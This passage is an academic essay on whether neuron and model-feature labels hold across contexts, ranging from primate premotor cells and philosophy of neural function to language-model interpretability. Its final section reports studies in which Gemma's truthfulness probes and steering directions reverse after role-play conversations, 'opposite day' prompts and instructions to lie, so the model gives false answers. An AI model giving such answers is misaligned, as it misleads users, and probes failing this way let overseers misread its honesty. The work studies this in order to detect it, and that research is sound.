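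Another result makes these units harder to label. The researchers trained one network only to catch rewarding objects. Weighted sums of the activity in its second half could reproduce the output of a separate network that had learned to avoid threats. Other weighted sums gave the probability that an object would hit the body within three steps, although the agent never had access to information from more than one step back. The units therefore resemble Pouget and Sejnowski's basis functions. A probe trained for reward and a probe trained for impact could both succeed on the same layer.

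### Objects that never make contact

The theory has more trouble explaining responses to objects that never touch the animal. In the premotor experiments, the ball always stopped short of the skin and had no value to the monkey. An agent on the grid would soon learn to ignore such a ball. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, ten falls without contact would reduce the value for an object one row up from 1 to 0.001. The monkey's neurons, however, kept responding to the ball. A defender of the theory could say that the monkey's experience with other objects carried over to the ball, and that a few weeks with a robot did not undo it.

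If the responses in the anaesthetised monkey also reflected action values, the monkey must have learned those values earlier, since it was not choosing between actions at the time.

Bufacchi and Iannetti discuss a similar problem. Some responses still depend on an object's distance when a transparent screen makes contact impossible, although a protective screen changes others. They argue that the brain works out the relevance of actions in stages, and that the early stages use only part of the available information. This allows fast defensive reactions but also causes some unnecessary ones, as when people in a cinema flinch at something flying towards them in a film. The argument is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a response that stays the same when contact becomes impossible can be attributed to an early stage instead of counting against the theory.

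### Impact prediction and learned regularities

Another theory is that responses near the body predict impact. On the grid, the two theories agree if the reward for contact is 1, there is no discount and the agent can only stay, because the value of staying then equals the probability of contact. They differ when the reward, the delay or the available actions change.

Bufacchi and Iannetti argue that impact prediction cannot explain why responses depend on valence, on social interactions or on sideways motion that is unlikely to end in a collision. They also cite an experiment in which people pressed a button when they felt a touch on the hand, face or chest. People responded faster to touch in all three places as a sound approached the body. A nearby sound moving away sped up only the response to touch on the hand. This fits the action theory because people may reach for a receding object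 with a hand but seldom want to touch it with their face or chest.

Noel and Serino (2019) commented on the theory in the same journal, in *High Action Values Occur Near Our Body*. As their title suggests, value and proximity usually increase together, so an experiment has to separate them deliberately. Both later contributed to a review by Bertoni, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), *Computational models of peripersonal space representation*, which favours another explanation. In their view, the brain detects regularities in how the body and its surroundings interact over space and time, and uses them to predict future interactions. Seeing an object beside the hand often comes just before feeling a touch on the hand, so a system that learns which signals occur together could link the two without any reward.

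An earlier model by Bertoni's group receives the position of an outside object in external or retinal coordinates, along with the position of the hand. Its connections start out random, and Hebbian learning strengthens those between units that are active together as the simulated body interacts with objects. *Peripersonal Space and Margin of Safety around the Body* (Roncone, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2016) applies a related idea to a humanoid robot. The robot learned from associations between sight and touch on its artificial skin, and could use what it learned to reach for or avoid objects.

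The other models in the review make different assumptions. In one family, the modellers gave strong connections to units with fields near the body and supplied the object's position in body-centred coordinates from the start. These models can reproduce stronger responses near the body but cannot explain how a field comes to follow an arm. Another model treats near-body space as a prior expectation, so the brain is more likely to combine the seen and felt positions of something if both are close to the body. This model describes how the senses combine, much like the account that Qi and colleagues tested with a virtual arm, and it requires no rewards.

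Both reward-based and reward-free learning can link vision to a body part, so finding body-centred units in a trained network does not show how the brain acquired its body-centred neurons. In their comment on the review, Tucciarelli and Longo (2026) similarly note that models do not always learn the way people or animals would.

A better test is to change the value or cost of an action while keeping the sensory regularities the same. *Idiosyncratic representation of peripersonal space* comes close to this. When the experimenters varied the expected value of stimuli by location, people's reaching and their measured near-body space both shifted. But reaching differently also changed people's experiences of contact, so learned regularities could explain the result too. In a poster, Fitzpatrick reports that near-body measures reflected the biomechanical cost of a possible movement towards the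 stimulus, which is easier to explain if the measures depend on actions.

The evidence for learned regularities is also mixed. Bertoni and colleagues cite a finding that the distance at which a visual stimulus affects touch depends on where the stimulus appeared in preceding trials. But *No effect of the short-term learning of object trajectories on multisensory perception* reports that learning how objects moved had no such effect near the body. A short experiment may not change expectations that people have built up over years, so this result is mainly evidence against fast learning.

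### Recordings of value and relevance

If value depends on the action, a brain area might encode the same reward differently for different movements. In *Embodied reinforcement learning in the primate cortico-basal ganglia system*, Giarrocco and Averbeck (2026) tested this by recording from eight areas of the macaque cortex and basal ganglia (deep brain structures that help select actions). The monkeys learned which stimuli led to a reward and responded with either an eye movement or a reach. Population activity encoded value along largely separate directions for eye movements and reaches, even in areas that researchers had thought represented value independently of movement.

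A decoder for one movement therefore recovered much less information about value in trials with the other. If the two directions were 80 degrees apart, for example, a readout along the eye-movement direction would capture only $\cos 80^\circ$, or 17 per cent, of a value signal along the reaching direction. A researcher who trained a probe on eye movements alone could wrongly conclude that an area had little information about value during reaches. The result supports Bufacchi and Iannetti's idea of separate maps for separate actions, although the experiment was about learning which stimuli were rewarded rather than contact with objects near the body.

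Bougou, Gamez and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical and context-dependent encoding of actions*, recorded from the motor cortex and the superior parietal lobule in two people with tetraplegia. One of them also did a task in which he was told to perform an action with a particular hand and then watched a video of the same or a different action. The researchers varied whether he had to attempt the instructed action, watch the video or do both. They then tried to decode the instructed action and the one in the video from the activity of his parietal neurons, where chance was 25 per cent.

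| Task | Decoding of the instructed action | Decoding of the action in the video |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt the instructed action and ignore the video | 91.9% | below 37%, which the researchers treat as chance |
| Watch the video and ignore the instruction | below 42%, near chance | 66.3% |
| Attempt the instructed action, then answer a question about the video | 97.5% | 52.9% |

The first and third tasks used the same kinds of instruction and video. Only the question at the end made the video relevant, and the participant answered it with an eye movement. From the motor cortex, the researchers could decode the instructed action when he attempted it, but they could decode the video only weakly at best in all three tasks.

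These results come from one person, who attempted movements he could not carry out. They show that what the parietal neurons encode about a visible action can depend on whether it matters to the task, but not that the neurons encode the value of contact. The participant only had to remember the video, and attention could also explain the difference.

Decoding accuracy also does not show whether the neurons' preferences changed. If ignoring the video reduced their gain almost to zero, decoding would fail even though each neuron still preferred the same action. In a separate task with both participants, about 31 per cent of the parietal units with reliable tuning had similar preferences among actions whether the person attempted an action or watched it. A change in gain is a reasonable explanation for at least those units.

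## Fixed meaning or meaning relative to context

A change in gain could explain the results of the video task, but it cannot explain the arm-centred premotor cells, because their preferred location moved. Cells like these support an argument against fixed descriptions:

1. A description of a unit should predict its responses to new inputs in every context in which the unit operates.
2. The unit's preferred stimulus differs between contexts.
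3. No description that mentions only the stimulus predicts the responses correctly in all of those contexts.

The description therefore has to mention the context.

Premise 3 follows almost directly from premise 2. A label that mentions only the stimulus gives the same prediction $\hat r(s)$ in every context, so its predicted peak never moves. If $s^*(c_1) \neq s^*(c_2)$, the prediction is wrong in at least one of the two contexts. For neuron S86, "path IV" is wrong when the arm is bent to the left, and "path III" is wrong when the arm is on the right.

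The words "in every context" in premise 1 exclude labels that are only right on average. In the worked example, a fixed description of the moving field predicted poorly when both arm positions were equally common but fairly well when one was much more common. Someone who only needs good predictions on average, and knows that the arm rarely moves, could reject the premise and keep the fixed label.

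### Changing the variable

The most serious objection is that premise 2 is true only because the experimenter measured the wrong thing. Suppose $s$ is the object's position and $c$ is the arm's. A fully arm-centred cell responds as $f(u)$, where $u = s - c$ is the object's position relative to the arm, and the preferred value of $u$ is zero in every context. The cell's response therefore means "an object near the arm" wherever the arm is. On this view, the cell's preference never changed, and "objects on the far right" was the wrong description of it.

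But you have to know where the arm is to work out $u$. The label "near the arm" therefore mentions the context, which is consistent with the argument's conclusion that a description must do so. The two sides predict the same firing rates and disagree only about which variables a label can use and still describe the stimulus alone.

A defender of fixed labels can fairly answer that every label for a place needs an origin. "Far right" means to the right of the monkey's trunk, or of its chair, and it is not obvious why an origin on the arm should count as context when an origin on the chair does not. Whether a description is fixed therefore depends on the choice of variables as well as on the neuron.

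However, the objection is too broad if $u$ can be any variable. If $u$ is the whole situation $(s,c)$, every unit has a fixed preference. If $u$ is the unit's own firing rate, the label becomes "whatever makes this cell fire", which is true in every context but can't be used to predict when the cell will fire.

The philosopher Daniel Burnston discusses a similar move in debates about whole brain areas. His *Computational neuroscience and localized neural function* (2016) criticises "computational absolutism", the view that a brain area always performs the same type of computation even if it processes different kinds of information. His summary in iCog's *Functional localisation* starts with the middle temporal area (MT), a visual area best known for its responses to motion. No single computational model describes everything MT does. A more general description can cover all of it, but the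 most general ones apply to virtually every brain area, so they cannot distinguish MT from its neighbours.

This suggests that when we choose a variable, a label that fits one unit in every context should also be false of most other units. "Near the upper arm" is true of S86 and false of the cells whose fields follow the face. "Whatever makes this cell fire" fails the test because it is true of every cell.

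### A constant rule with a changing referent

Some ordinary words also pick out different things in different contexts. In *Demonstratives*, the philosopher David Kaplan calls them indexicals. The meaning of an indexical is a rule that uses some aspect of the context to determine what the word refers to. The rule for "I" is that it refers to the agent of the context, roughly the speaker, so two people who say "I" follow the same rule but refer to different people.

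Kaplan, in *On the Logic of Demonstratives*, calls the rule the character of an expression, and he calls what the expression contributes on a given occasion its content. When he said "I was insulted yesterday" on 21 April 1973, the content was roughly that David Kaplan is insulted on 20 April 1973. If someone else had said it, or he had said it a day later, the character would have been the same but the content would have been different.

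For a neuron, the rule corresponds to the whole function $D(\cdot)$, which assigns a set of stimuli to each context, and the referent corresponds to the set $D(c)$ in one context. S86's rule is "objects near the upper arm", so the place it picks out depends on where the arm is. When the arm moves, the rule stays the same but the referent changes, so whether the cell's meaning changes depends on which of the two "meaning" refers to.

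The comparison also shows why we need to specify which context the rule uses. In Kaplan's example of the answering machine message "I am not here now", the word "now" refers to the time of playback rather than the time of recording. Similarly, "near the arm" could refer to the arm's actual position or to the brain's estimate of it, and the false-arm experiments separated these two.

The analogy is limited because a neuron's rule is a regularity that experimenters infer from its responses. Competent speakers already know the rule for "I", at least implicitly, and the word refers to the speaker even if he believes he is someone else. If S86 fires when nothing is near the arm, experimenters have to decide whether the response is an error or their rule is wrong, and no linguistic convention can settle the question.

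A function $D(\cdot)$ also exists for every unit, however disorderly its responses, because one can always list the unit's preferred stimuli in each context. Kaplan's distinction therefore does not show whether a unit has one meaning that applies across contexts or a collection of unrelated ones.

### Four test cases

| Unit | Effect of context | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Arm-centred cell | Preferred place moves | One relation: "near the arm" |
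| Gain-modulated cell | Strength changes, preferred place stays | A fixed place, plus a rule for the strength |
| Unit that reverses sign with the task | Best and worst stimuli swap | One relation if something predicts the swap, otherwise a list of conditions |
| Unit that responds to unrelated things | Possibly none | A list of stimuli |

A gain-modulated cell has the same preferred stimulus in every context, so premise 2 is false of it and a fixed label for that stimulus is correct. But predicting its firing rate still requires knowing the context. The description therefore needs to mention context only if premise 1 requires it to give the strength of the response, not just the preferred stimulus.

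For a unit that reverses sign, suppose the response is

$$r(s,c) = r_0 + c\,g(s),$$

with $c = 1$ in one task and $c = -1$ in the other. The stimulus that raises the firing rate most in the first task lowers it most in the second. If the tasks are equally common, the average response is $r_0$ for every stimulus, so a fixed description explains none of the variance. A single relation may still cover both tasks. The motor neurons in the pliers experiment reversed their preferred hand movement, but "closing on the object" described them with either tool.

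A harder example comes from the nucleus accumbens, a deep brain structure that contributes to both desire and fear. Barack (2024), in *Context and Neural Function*, describes an experiment in which Reynolds and Berridge injected rats' nucleus accumbens with a drug that disrupts excitatory signals. They placed the rats in a quiet, home-like environment, a neutral one or a noisy one, and measured eating, drinking and defensive movements. At many sites in the middle of the structure, the behaviour that the injection produced switched from appetitive in the quiet environment to fearful in the noisy one. Sites at the two ends did not switch. The experiment tests labels for the behaviour that a site generates, not for a neuron's preferred stimulus.

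"Desire in the quiet environment and dread in the noisy one" lists two cases. Since rats prefer the quiet environment, a possible relation is "desire in surroundings the rat likes and dread in surroundings it dislikes". This relation predicts that the middle sites would also switch to dread in a quiet cage that smelled of a predator. Until someone tests a prediction like this, the relation has little more support than the list.

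A unit can respond to several unrelated things without its meaning depending on context. For example, the automatic label for the first unit of GPT-2 Small covers mentions of a basketball player and runs of repeated numerals. If the unit responds to both regardless of the surrounding text, "this player or repeated numerals" is a correct fixed description, and adding context to it would not give the two stimuli anything in common.

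### What makes a relation more than a list

A description relative to the arm can be shorter than a list of a cell's preferred path at each arm position. Suppose the cell prefers one of four paths at each position. Recording each preference takes two binary digits, so the list needs 4 digits for two positions and 200 for a hundred. The phrase "the path nearest the upper arm" stays the same length however many positions there are, but with only two positions, the list is at least as short.

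How short a description is also depends on the vocabulary. Someone could invent a word that means "this basketball player or repeated numerals" and use it to label the GPT-2 unit, but the label would be short only because the word's definition lists both.

Prediction in new contexts is a better test. A list has no entry for an untested arm position, whereas "near the arm" predicts where the response will peak. The prediction can also fail, as it did for the neuron that added two inputs with linear gains. An experimenter who tested only the two ends of the arm's range would accept a relation that fails at the middle position.

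A third test is whether other cells can use the unit's activity in the same way in every context. A neuron that helps to pull the arm away from approaching objects could use S86's firing as a warning wherever the arm is, though it would need further signals to choose a direction of movement. A neuron that receives input from a sign-reversing unit also needs a signal indicating the current task, or it will respond the wrong way in one of the tasks. If the receiving cells use a signal in the same way across contexts, the relation an experimenter has noticed is also one the brain relies on.

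These tests can give different results. A short relation might predict every response of a cell even if no other cell uses its output in that way. A cell whose own responses have no simple description may still contribute to a useful combination.

### Brette's objection to neural codes

Neuroscientists often say that a neuron "encodes" a stimulus, but Brette (2018), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, argues that this is often misleading. One of his reasons is that the code depends on details of the experiment that are not in the spike count. For example, an arm-centred neuron fires at the same rate for an object on the left or the right, provided the arm is there too. Someone can infer the object's position from the rate only if they already know where the arm is.

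In *Neural coding*, his reply to the 27 commentaries on his article, Brette (2019) gives the example of sensory adaptation, in which a neuron's firing rate falls while a stimulus stays constant. Adaptation can increase the information that spikes carry about the stimulus, but only for a reader who knows how the code has changed. The experimenter knows this, but someone who claims that the brain decodes the spikes has to explain how the brain keeps track of every change without separate access to the stimulus.

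De Wit and colleagues replied that the important question is what the brain, rather than the experimenter, might be able to decode. Brette objects that "decode" is then only a metaphor, because the brain turns spikes into more neural activity, whereas an experimenter turns them back into a stimulus parameter such as an angle. Lehky and Sereno proposed looking at the responses of whole populations and the relations between them. Brette answers that a population's responses can be related without representing that relation, because it is the observer who notices it.

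This exchange combines two problems. The first is that a neuron's firing rate is ambiguous, because it is compatible with several combinations of stimulus and context. Populations of neurons can reduce this ambiguity, as Pouget and Sejnowski showed by simulating gain-modulated units. The second problem is what makes any activity, ambiguous or not, *about* an object. Adding neurons does not solve that, so Brette's answer to Lehky and Sereno is reasonable as a point about meaning, but it does not show that the ambiguity remains.

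The primary visual cortex is a more direct case of context-dependent coding, because its neurons' tuning curves depend on the animal's task. Gilbert and Li suggest that this causes no confusion, because higher areas instruct the neurons to perform a particular calculation and interpret the returning signal accordingly. The higher area therefore already has the context, $c$. Brette asks what happens if a neuron receives conflicting instructions from several higher areas, and what coordinates those areas. These questions show that the explanation is incomplete, but a receiving area could still have the context it needs.

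Brette also argues that coding explanations treat the brain as a chain in which each stage sends messages to the next, although the brain and its surroundings influence each other continuously. Barack and Jaegle replied that each pair of elements can be linked in this way even if causation in the whole system is circular. Brette countered with the example of three gears that all touch one another. Any two would turn together, but all three lock. Knowing how each pair behaves therefore doesn't help explain the whole unless one also knows how the parts are arranged.

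Brette rejects the assumption that animals' mental representations are neural encodings, but he does not deny that animals have such representations. Some commentators nonetheless read him as an opponent of representation, and others regretted that he still accepted it. His objection applies to both fixed and context-relative labels. "Near the arm" summarizes S86's responses better than "far right", but both describe a correlation that an experimenter found, and neither shows how the monkey uses it.

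### Burnston's contextualism about brain areas

Burnston is more optimistic about assigning functions to parts of the brain. He argues that an area can have different functions in different contexts and that neuroscientists can still tell areas apart by their functions. He uses the term "absolutism" for the opposing view that each part has a single function.

Burnston's main example is MT, which textbooks describe as representing motion. Over 93 per cent of its cells also respond to coarse depth, the rough distance of an object from the viewer, and many do so even when the object is stationary. Most respond to the tilt or slant of surfaces. The area also responds to colour when colour helps to resolve an ambiguous motion. He argues that dividing MT into specialised subregions would not restore a single function, because the cells that represent depth are too numerous and too regularly arranged.

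He therefore recommends describing the area with a list of functions, each tied to the contexts in which the area performs it. Researchers can add to the list, and it can still distinguish areas with similar entries. For example, the visual area V4, like MT, represents some forms of motion, colour and depth, but it also represents surfaces that bulge towards the viewer, which MT does not.

Critics worry that an open list cannot support good explanations, because it doesn't determine what an area will do in a new context. Burnston replies that researchers can start with the hypothesis that the area performs one of its known functions in the new context. They may find that this is correct, that the area contributes nothing, or that it does something new, in which case they extend the list. He says this kind of reasoning has guided research on MT.

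This is a good account of how research proceeds, but it gives up the strict form of premise 1, because none of the three outcomes would refute the list. Burnston accepts this, since he wants a description to structure investigation and thinks law-like predictions are unavailable if functions really do vary. When a relation such as "near the arm" yields risky predictions that turn out to be correct, it is more informative than an open list.

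The MT evidence also supports context-dependent preferences less strongly than it supports multiple functions. Burnston reports that the cells' tuning for depth is independent of their tuning for motion. If this means that a cell prefers the same direction of motion at every depth, its preferred stimulus is a fixed combination, such as "leftward and near". Its firing rate would still be ambiguous, because an increase could reflect a change in either property, and another area would need more information to interpret it.

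Burnston does not take context-dependence as evidence that we cannot understand the brain through its parts. In *Getting over Atomism*, he proposes "contextualist decomposition", which means assigning functions to parts within particular contexts and looking for the principles that organise them. In *Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems*, he also argues that context-sensitivity does not imply that mechanistic explanation fails.

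### Barack's defence of constant competences

Barack accepts most of Burnston's evidence but distinguishes between having a function and performing it. He borrows the distinction from linguistics, where a speaker who makes occasional errors is still competent in the language. When a monkey looks at a stationary picture, MT has no motion to signal, but it keeps the ability to signal motion. MT may therefore be competent to signal both motion and depth in every context, while the context determines which it does.

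Burnston had anticipated this kind of objection. He replied that neuroscientists want to know what an area contributes to behaviour, and that this contribution depends on which of its abilities the area is using at the time. Barack answers that explanations in neuroscience also generalise over many occasions, including some when a part fails to perform its function. He thinks that evolution, development, learning and control processes in the brain can all provide a standard for what counts as failure. Such a standard would help with the case in which S86 fires when nothing is near the arm, if researchers could establish which function the cell acquired.

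The middle sites of the nucleus accumbens seem to create a problem for this view. If competences hold in every context, the same site is always competent to produce both desire and dread. Barack solves the problem by separating the context a part is in from the context in which it would perform the function. He borrows an example from the philosopher Colin Klein, in which a piston compresses fuel and air to speed up a vehicle but can also compress air to slow it down. While the vehicle accelerates, it is still true that the piston can compress air during braking. Likewise, while a rat is in the noisy environment, it is still true that the site would generate desire in the quiet one.

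In the earlier notation, let $D_p(c)$ be what a part does in context $c$ when its connections and chemistry are in state $p$. Burnston applies "function" to the value $D_p(c)$, which changes with $c$, while Barack applies it to entries in the whole map $D_p(\cdot)$, which are the same whichever context the part is in. The difference resembles Kaplan's distinction between content and character, and much of the disagreement is about which of the two to call the function.

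Barack allows that the map itself can change, for instance after a stroke or through learning. Opioid addiction can alter how the nucleus accumbens responds to opioids, so a prediction about their effects assumes that the animal is not addicted. But a change in the network around a part does not always change the map. Barack discusses neurons in the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, that help to direct both eye movements and attention. Other areas determine which of these the neurons contribute to at a given moment, but the neurons remain competent to do both. They would lose a competence only if joining one network cut off something they needed for the other, such as their connection to the nerves that move the eyes.

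The monitor experiment with monkeys may show a change in the map, because responses around the image of the hand appeared only after training. The evidence is indirect, since the researchers recorded different cells before and after. If individual cells did change, they acquired the ability to respond "near the visible hand" on the monitor through training, rather than having it all along.

Barack's view also has a weakness. Any table of responses, even an arbitrary one like the GPT-2 unit's two unrelated entries, can be redescribed as a constant competence to respond in those ways. Calling the competence constant therefore explains little, and most of the explanatory value has to come from a short relation that predicts new cases.

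### Meaning and the users of a signal

Some accounts tie a signal's meaning to the systems that use it. In an influential version that the philosopher Ruth Millikan developed in the 1980s, a signal's content depends on what must be true of the world for its users to perform the functions they were selected for. On this account, S86's firing means "something is near the arm" if the cells that receive it help the monkey deal with things near its arm, whatever coordinates the experimenter chooses.

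Reversal learning shows how a signal's meaning might change while the signal stays the same. An animal first learns that a tone predicts a reward and then that it predicts punishment. According to The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience*, the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area involved in evaluating outcomes, interprets identical inputs from the auditory cortex differently after the reversal. "This tone" is still a correct label for the input, but a label for its effect has to mention what the animal has learned.

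In their commentary on Brette, Mirski and Bickhard argue that an encoding needs an interpreter who already knows the code and what it stands for. Explaining this knowledge by another code leads to a regress. An account based on users avoids the regress if it describes users by what they do, such as withdrawing the arm, without assuming that they first read a message.

Burnston raises the practical problem that if MT represents motion at one time and depth at another, the areas that receive its signals must respond to them differently in each case. He suggests that the same activity might carry different kinds of information in different temporal patterns, so that a receiving area could separate them. Otherwise, a receiving area with fixed connections would have to get the context from its other inputs.

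Looking at what uses a neuron's signal can also correct a convincing label. For decades, researchers thought that neurons in the lateral superior olive, a part of the brainstem, encoded the difference in loudness between the two ears. The firing rates they recorded did vary with that difference, as models of sound localisation required. But Brette cites later work which found that experimenters had mistakenly been recording local interneurons instead of the principal neurons, which send signals to other areas. The principal neurons had been missed because they fire only briefly in response to sounds from one side.

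For S86, this evidence is missing, because the premotor recordings did not identify the cells that receive its output. Different kinds of downstream cells may also use the same output. The gain-modulated units in Pouget and Sejnowski's simulation, for example, supplied both a head-centred and an eye-centred output. If meaning depends on use, those units have no single reference frame, and a complete description has to specify what receives their output as well as the context. The superior colliculus may be simpler. Barack mentions that one description, the relative value of orienting to a location, might cover its neurons' roles in both eye movements and attention. This is close to an action value, and both functions would then use the same signal.

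## Language-model features whose meaning changes with context

Researchers can test whether a label holds in every context more easily in a language model than in a monkey, because they can put the same question after many different texts and read the same direction in the activations each time. Some labels fail this test, and finding out why is often harder. The feature's meaning may have changed with the text, or the label may have been wrong from the start.

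*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes an early example from BERT, a Google language model. Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning when the researchers looked at the sentences in one dataset that activated it most, but a different meaning when they used another dataset. The same thing happened with directions, which are linear combinations of neurons.

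"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traces the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. The sentences that most activate a neuron can therefore be similar because of what the dataset contains. More recent work has found that a feature's label can also become inaccurate within a single conversation.

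### A direction for factuality

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They had a language model write yes/no questions and rewrite each one so that the opposite answer became correct, then removed ambiguous questions by hand. "Yes" and "no" were therefore correct equally often, so a probe couldn't succeed just by telling the two words apart. Generic questions covered the model's identity and basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Others concerned the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences).

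The researchers gave the model each question with both possible answers and recorded its activations at the word "Yes" or "No". They fitted a logistic regression on 90 per cent of the generic questions to predict whether the answer was correct, and kept the other 10 per cent for testing. If $\phi(q,a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, the margin is

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i,a_i^+) - \phi(q_i,a_i^-)\big],$$

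where $a_i^+$ is the correct answer and $a_i^-$ the incorrect one.

Suppose the probe gives the correct answer a score of 3 and the incorrect one a score of −2, so the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation lowers both scores by 4, the question still adds 5, because the constant cancels out. If it halves both scores, the question adds 2.5. The question lowers the margin only if the incorrect answer scores higher. An added constant or gain modulation, such as this halving, therefore can't make the margin negative, but a negative margin doesn't mean that every question reversed.

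### Opposite day

The first test used a short scripted exchange in which the user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples with false answers followed. The margin for held-out science questions shrank substantially after the announcement and was negative after the examples. A direction for ethics, fitted on questions about right and wrong, also reversed.

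One explanation is that the probe had found the answer the model would give. This normally matches the correct answer, because training favors factual answers. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the probe on generic questions both with no preceding text and after the opposite-day prompt. To work in both cases, the new direction had to separate correct from incorrect answers even when the prompt called for the incorrect one.

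### Conversations that reverse the direction

The researchers then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not produced. One was a published conversation about a model's consciousness. The other was a role play in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. They included dramatic material because the correct answers are less debatable.

With the refitted probe, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. Gemma's own answers changed similarly. The table gives the share of questions it answered correctly.

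| Questions | No preceding text | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The fall to 63.3 per cent on identity questions suggests that the chakras conversation affected more than its own topic, as we would expect if the model is playing a god.

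The reversal didn't depend on who wrote the replies, since the result was similar when the researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma answer for itself. In a scripted argument between two language models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. The researchers also added an exchange to the end of the chakras conversation in which the model criticised its earlier replies. This moved the margin for chakra questions partway back, though not above zero. It also lowered the margin for generic questions, though Gemma still answered 94.8 per cent of them correctly.

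Stories changed the margin much less than the conversations did. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed it, and a story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious changed it somewhat more. So unusual claims in the preceding text aren't enough to produce an effect as large as that of the conversations.

The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little reliable change, perhaps because it uses context less. The opposite-day reversal also occurred in Qwen3 14B, a model from Alibaba. The researchers couldn't test the consciousness conversation on Qwen because it answered only 52.2 per cent of those questions correctly even with no preceding text.

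They also tried contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that classifies yes/no answers consistently, without using labels for which answers are correct. It often did worse than chance on topic questions after a conversation, and sometimes on generic questions too.

### Steering with opposite effects

The probe uses activations from after the answer has appeared, so it can't show what causes the model to give that answer. To test steering, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a different direction at the token just before the answer, to predict whether the correct answer was "yes". With no preceding text, adding this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras, but after the chakras conversation it made "no" more likely. For questions about consciousness, steering had similar effects with and without the conversation.

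The description "pushes the model towards yes" is therefore correct for this direction in some contexts and backwards in another. Testing the direction in one long conversation wouldn't have revealed this.

The researchers tested few conversations and concepts because each conversation needs its own questions. They could not verify that the factuality direction affects behaviour, since the steering experiment used a different direction at a different token. Asking a question might change the role the model is playing. They did not identify the mechanism behind the reversals.

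### True for the role, or never about truth

Lampinen and colleagues think the reversals are consistent with role play. If the direction tracks "true according to the role being played", it follows one rule throughout, just as an arm-centred receptive field does when an object's position is measured from the arm. This would explain why the margin swings during an argument and why stories have little effect, since a storyteller doesn't claim that the story is true.

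Alternatively, the probe may never have found a direction for factuality. Its training questions came from only two contexts, and any property that matches the truth in both would have worked equally well. The table compares three such properties with the refitted probe. A plus means that the correct answer to a question has the property or, for the probe, that the probe ranks the correct answer above the incorrect one.

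| Context and question | Actually true | Reply the model should give | True according to the role | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preceding text, generic | + | + | + | + |
| Opposite day, generic | + | − | + | + |
| Chakras conversation, generic | + | + | + | + |
| Chakras conversation, on topic | + | − | − | − |

The second row rules out the expected reply, and the fourth rules out actual truth. "True according to the role" fits all four, because someone playing opposite day still knows which answers are false. But the probe was trained only on the first two rows, where actual truth and truth for the role agree, so it could not have learned to distinguish them. Other properties might also fit all four rows, such as agreement with what the model has already said about the topic.

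One test would have the model play a fraud who promotes chakras but privately admits that the claims are false. The margin should stay positive if the direction tracks what the role believes, and become negative if it tracks what the role says. A second test would ask about beliefs that fit the role but haven't come up in the conversation. Here the margin should reverse if the direction tracks what is true for the role, but not if it tracks agreement with earlier statements.

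Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, ran something close to the second test. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, and compared false statements the figure would have accepted with false statements the figure would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light. If truth probes track what is true for the role, they should score the aether claim as true while the model plays Darwin.

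Prompting made the model adopt the persona in all identity tests but changed the probe's scores little. Even fine-tuning the model on 300 in-character answers per persona raised the scores of the period beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43, on a scale where 0 is the average score for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. Statements that were true both then and now scored 0.86.

The results count against a simple rule of "true for the role", but the role still had some effect. In all 15 historical personas, prompting lowered scores less for falsehoods the persona would have believed than for falsehoods it would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues also caution that their probes may track something related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because a persona prompt differs from a long conversation in which the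 model has already defended a claim.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, separated truth from what a user expects. They told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that false statements met the user's expectation and true ones violated it. They scored each probe by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen expected statement higher than a randomly chosen unexpected one. A probe for truth should score near 0 and a probe for expected statements near 1. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored about 0.55, close to chance, so they tracked neither reliably.

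A probe trained on all the types of truth and lying together did well on each, so one direction can track both the truth in ordinary statements and the expected falsehoods under the pretence. But because the training data included the pretence, the result doesn't show that the probe would work for a new role.

Whether a feature's meaning changes with context may also depend on the layer. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, fitted one factuality direction while a model answered honestly and another while it followed an instruction to lie. The two directions were roughly parallel once the model had separated true statements from false ones, but in later layers they became perpendicular and then nearly opposite. The same happened with the direction for left and right when the model had to answer from another person's point of view.

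On this account, earlier layers represent the facts and later layers transform them into the answer the task requires. The researchers tested this by copying the activity of a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, from lying runs into honest ones. This shifted both the answers and the factuality direction towards those in the lying runs, while copying the same number of random heads had almost no effect. They conclude that the changes in the answers and the direction have a common cause, not that the rotation itself produces the lies.

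In the chakras conversation, Lampinen and colleagues found the reversal as soon as they could read factuality reliably, about a third of the way through the model, and it persisted in later layers. If the conversation worked in the same way as an instruction to lie, an early-layer probe should have stayed correct. Either a long conversation changes the representation earlier than an instruction to lie does, or the discrepancy comes from differences in models and methods. Running both prompts on one model with the same probe would help to distinguish these explanations.

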